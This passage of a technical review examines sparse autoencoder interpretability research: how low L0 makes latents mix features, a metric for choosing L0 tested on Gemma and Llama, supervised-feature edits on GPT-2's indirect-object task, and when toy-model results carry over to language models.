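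A larger experiment used 50 randomly correlated features in 100 dimensions, with frequencies falling from 34.5% to 5%. The paper gives the true L0 as 11, although those frequencies add up to slightly under 10. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the true features. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features, and the latents for common features were affected most. With an L0 of 18, some latents were mixtures but many were correct.

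The mixtures also reconstructed the data better than the true features did. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the true features and held to the same L0 had an error of 4.88. At an L0 of 1 or 2, the trained SAEs explained more than twice as much variance as the one with the true features. On the usual plot of reconstruction against sparsity, the SAE with the true features would therefore look worse than the trained ones.

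At $k = 10$ in the Shakespeare model, reconstructions from staircase SAEs raised the model's loss less than those from other designs of equal size. If the right $k$ for that model is above 10, part of this advantage could come from mixing features more effectively. Nobody knows the right $k$ there, and Fillingham and colleagues didn't vary it.

### Looking for the right L0 in a language model

A language model's true L0 is unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso needed a way to detect mixing without knowing the features. They reasoned that a latent that represents one feature should be nearly perpendicular to most inputs, since most inputs don't contain that feature. A latent that mixes many features will have larger dot products with inputs that contain any of them.

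To compute their measure for a batch of $b$ inputs, they take $(x - b_{\mathrm{dec}}) \cdot d_i$ for every input and every latent, sort the results from largest to smallest, and use the one at position $n \times b$. The value of $n$ should be well above any plausible L0 and at most about half the number of latents. A low value of the measure suggests that inactive latents are nearly perpendicular to the inputs. In the 50-feature data, they tested L0 values from 2 to 25 with five seeds each, and the measure was lowest at an L0 of 11 for both values of $n$ they tried.

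They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B and compared the measure with accuracy on more than 100 probing tasks. In both models the measure rose steeply when L0 was low, as in the artificial data. Probing performance was best just before this rise, at an L0 of around 200.

The match is good but incomplete. The curve for Llama had a clear minimum, like the one in the artificial data, but the curve for layer 5 of Gemma had its lowest point somewhere along a long, nearly flat stretch. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore changed the rule from finding the minimum to finding the "elbow" where the steep rise begins. That rule agrees with the probing results, but they chose it after seeing those results, so it needs a test on models they didn't use to choose it.

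Their choice of $n$ may contribute to the odd shapes. With $n = 16{,}000$, the measure is a value just above the middle of the sorted list. For a bell-shaped distribution around zero, that value is about 3% of a standard deviation, so a slight shift of the whole distribution could change it as much as a change in spread would. At layer 12 of Gemma, BatchTopK SAEs gave a minimum between 200 and 250 for every $n$ they tried, while JumpReLU SAEs had a clear minimum only at $n = 16{,}000$.

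Gemma also gave a mixed result that was not seen with the artificial data. At an L0 of 750, most dot products were closer to zero than at 200, which suggests cleaner latents, but a large group had high values, which suggests the opposite. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that 750 is too high for some latents and too low for others. If so, a language model has no single L0 that is exactly correct, as the toy model with 50 features does, only an approximate one. This would also explain why JumpReLU SAEs, which set a separate threshold for each latent, did much better than BatchTopK at probing when L0 was high.

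The general prediction that a low L0 mixes features therefore has good support in two language models. The evidence is indirect because probing accuracy is only a proxy for how well the true features were recovered, but probing was the test that agreed best with known features in Chanin's later audit. The L0 of 200 applies to particular layers of models with one to two billion parameters, and the best value for GPT-2 Small or Pythia could be quite different.

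This makes it hard to choose $k$ when studying connections between latents. With 200 active latents on each side of a layer, a token could have up to 40,000 edges, compared with 1,024 when $k = 32$, the value Farnik and colleagues used. But if 32 is too few, the latents contain pieces of one another's features, and some of the edges exist only because of that mixing. A fair comparison of Jacobian, staircase and top-k SAEs would have to repeat the edge measurements at several values of $k$.

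### Comparing latents with supervised features

An alternative to artificial data is a task where researchers already understand much of what a language model represents. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) uses the indirect object task described earlier, this time in GPT-2 Small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the model should answer "Mary". Earlier work traced the attention heads involved and found that three attributes matter: the name of the indirect object, the name of the repeated subject, and which of them comes first.

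They built a feature for each value of each attribute by averaging. For example, the feature for Mary as the indirect object is

$$u_{\mathrm{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[x \mid \text{Mary is the indirect object}] - \mathbb{E}[x],$$

where $x$ is the output of one attention head. An activation is then approximately the overall average plus three of these features. To change the indirect object from Mary to Alex, one subtracts $u_{\mathrm{Mary}}$ and adds $u_{\mathrm{Alex}}$. The edit succeeds if the model then predicts the same token as it does with the activation from a real prompt about Alex.

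SAE latents don't come with labels, and several of them might share the work of one supervised feature. Makelov and colleagues therefore searched for the best few latents to remove and add for each edit, without requiring that the latents be interpretable. This freedom creates a loophole. If an SAE had a separate latent for every combination of two names and an order, about 100,000 in all, swapping one latent would change any attribute perfectly but would also replace everything else. To detect this, they measured how much of the reconstruction an edit removes. The share that belongs to latent $i$ is

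$$\frac{z_i d_i \cdot (\hat{x} - b_{\mathrm{dec}})}{\lVert \hat{x} - b_{\mathrm{dec}} \rVert_2^2},$$

and the shares of all active latents add up to 1.

With top-k SAEs, the researchers could edit attributes by removing one latent and adding another, about as accurately as with the supervised features and without replacing much more of the activation. Gated SAEs also did well, while SAEs with an L1 penalty were markedly worse. An SAE with a frozen random decoder did much worse than a trained one, so this test separates learned from random directions better than several of the standard scores do.

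However, these SAEs had two advantages over an ordinary SAE. Makelov and colleagues trained them only on sentences from the task, and they set $k$ to 3, the number of supervised features active in each sentence. This in effect created a toy setting inside a real language model, with a handful of attributes that vary independently and a known L0. When they instead trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on general web text, the reconstructions lost much of the information the task needs, and edits were even less accurate. They don't report the same test for top-k SAEs trained on web text.

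The nearest substitute is a test on a smaller model with 33 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. The prompts describe a child who loves an animal and a sport, and end with "really loved both". Makelov and colleagues checked whether the model ranked the right animal above the other five and the right sport above the other eight. When they edited the animal using supervised features, the model preferred the new animal in 73% of cases, close to the 77% they got by inserting the activation from a real prompt, and the sport stayed correct in 83% of cases.

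Here they trained the top-k SAEs on the model's full training data, with $k$ set to 32 or 64 and up to 16,384 latents. The SAEs explained a good share of the variance, but swapping two, four, six or eight latents did not achieve the full effect of the supervised features. The larger model thus gave the better result, the opposite of what we would expect if small models were simply easier. The tasks and the values of $k$ also differ, so the cause isn't certain, but the results within GPT-2 suggest that the SAE's training data matters more than the model's size.

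While training their SAEs on GPT-2, Makelov and colleagues noticed that the SAEs tended to favour features with large magnitudes and to split a single concept among many latents. They then reproduced both tendencies in toy models. Reproducing known effects helps to explain them, but it is weaker evidence that toy models can predict what happens in language models than the absorption and L0 experiments, where the language-model test came after the toy one.

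### When a toy result carries over

These cases suggest that a toy result is most likely to hold in a language model when it has a known mechanism that depends on the SAE's training rather than on the network. Absorption and hedging follow from minimising reconstruction error with few active latents, which every SAE described here does in some form. Similarly, the Jacobian penalty makes the Jacobian sparser in nearly every network where researchers have tried it, because the loss directly rewards sparsity.

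Staircase SAEs should need fewer edges for features that pass through a layer unchanged, but how many features do so, and how much features drift, depends on the network and the layer. The benefit appeared in only one block of the Shakespeare model, so there was little reason to expect it throughout GPT-2. The Jacobian loss guarantees a sparser Jacobian but lowers reconstruction quality somewhat, and whether this helps preserve the model's behaviour with fewer edges also depends on the network.

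Using the same measure in both settings matters most when comparing the size of an effect. Fillingham and colleagues' 38.7% improvement in GPT-2 isn't comparable with the 59.7% improvement in the toy model (52% after correcting the units), because one test covers up to half of a staircase pair's possible edges and the other covers less than a thousandth. The difference therefore doesn't measure how much of the benefit remains at scale, although they treat it as if it does. Absorption carried over even though Chanin and colleagues compared latents with true directions in the toy model and with spelling labels in the language model. They were predicting only that the effect exists, which different measures can confirm.

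Artificial data must include the property that causes an effect, but it can be unrealistic in other respects. Absorption appeared with only four features when one implied another, and hedging appeared with five correlated features. Neither effect would have appeared with independent features. Predicting numerical results requires much more realistic data. The best L0 was sharply defined in the 50-feature data but covered a broad range in Gemma, and the sentences about Mary and John made top-k SAEs look better than they may be on ordinary text. SynthSAEBench, which combines hierarchy, correlation and uneven frequencies, reproduces several known differences between SAE designs, whereas BatchTopK and JumpReLU failed almost completely on the simpler data of Korznikov and colleagues.

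The effect of changes to the architecture is less clear. The Shakespeare model uses DynamicTanh in place of LayerNorm, while Pythia and the standard GPT-2 Small use LayerNorm. Fillingham and colleagues cite evidence that models with DynamicTanh perform as well as ordinary ones, but models that perform equally well may still represent features differently. The comparison within the Shakespeare model is fair because all three SAE designs are trained on the same modified network. Training top-k and staircase SAEs on an otherwise identical model with LayerNorm could show whether the modification affects the ranking, since neither design needs a Jacobian. According to Delisle and Tan, a single direction also accounts for 97% of the variance at GPT-2's middle layer, and nobody has reported whether the Shakespeare model has anything similar.

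Tests at only two sizes can't separate these explanations. GPT-2 Small is much larger than the Shakespeare model, but it also differs in training text, tokens, dictionary size and the number of prompts in the test. Testing a series of models with the same design, at perhaps one, ten and fifty million parameters, would show whether the staircase's disadvantage grows steadily with size or appears only in the last layer of GPT-2. The crosscoder penalty described earlier has this kind of support, because the trade-off was similar in Pythia models across three orders of magnitude in size. The Jacobian results on Pythia cover three sizes, but the largest is only six times the smallest, and the smallest has more than 300 times as many parameters as the Shakespeare model.
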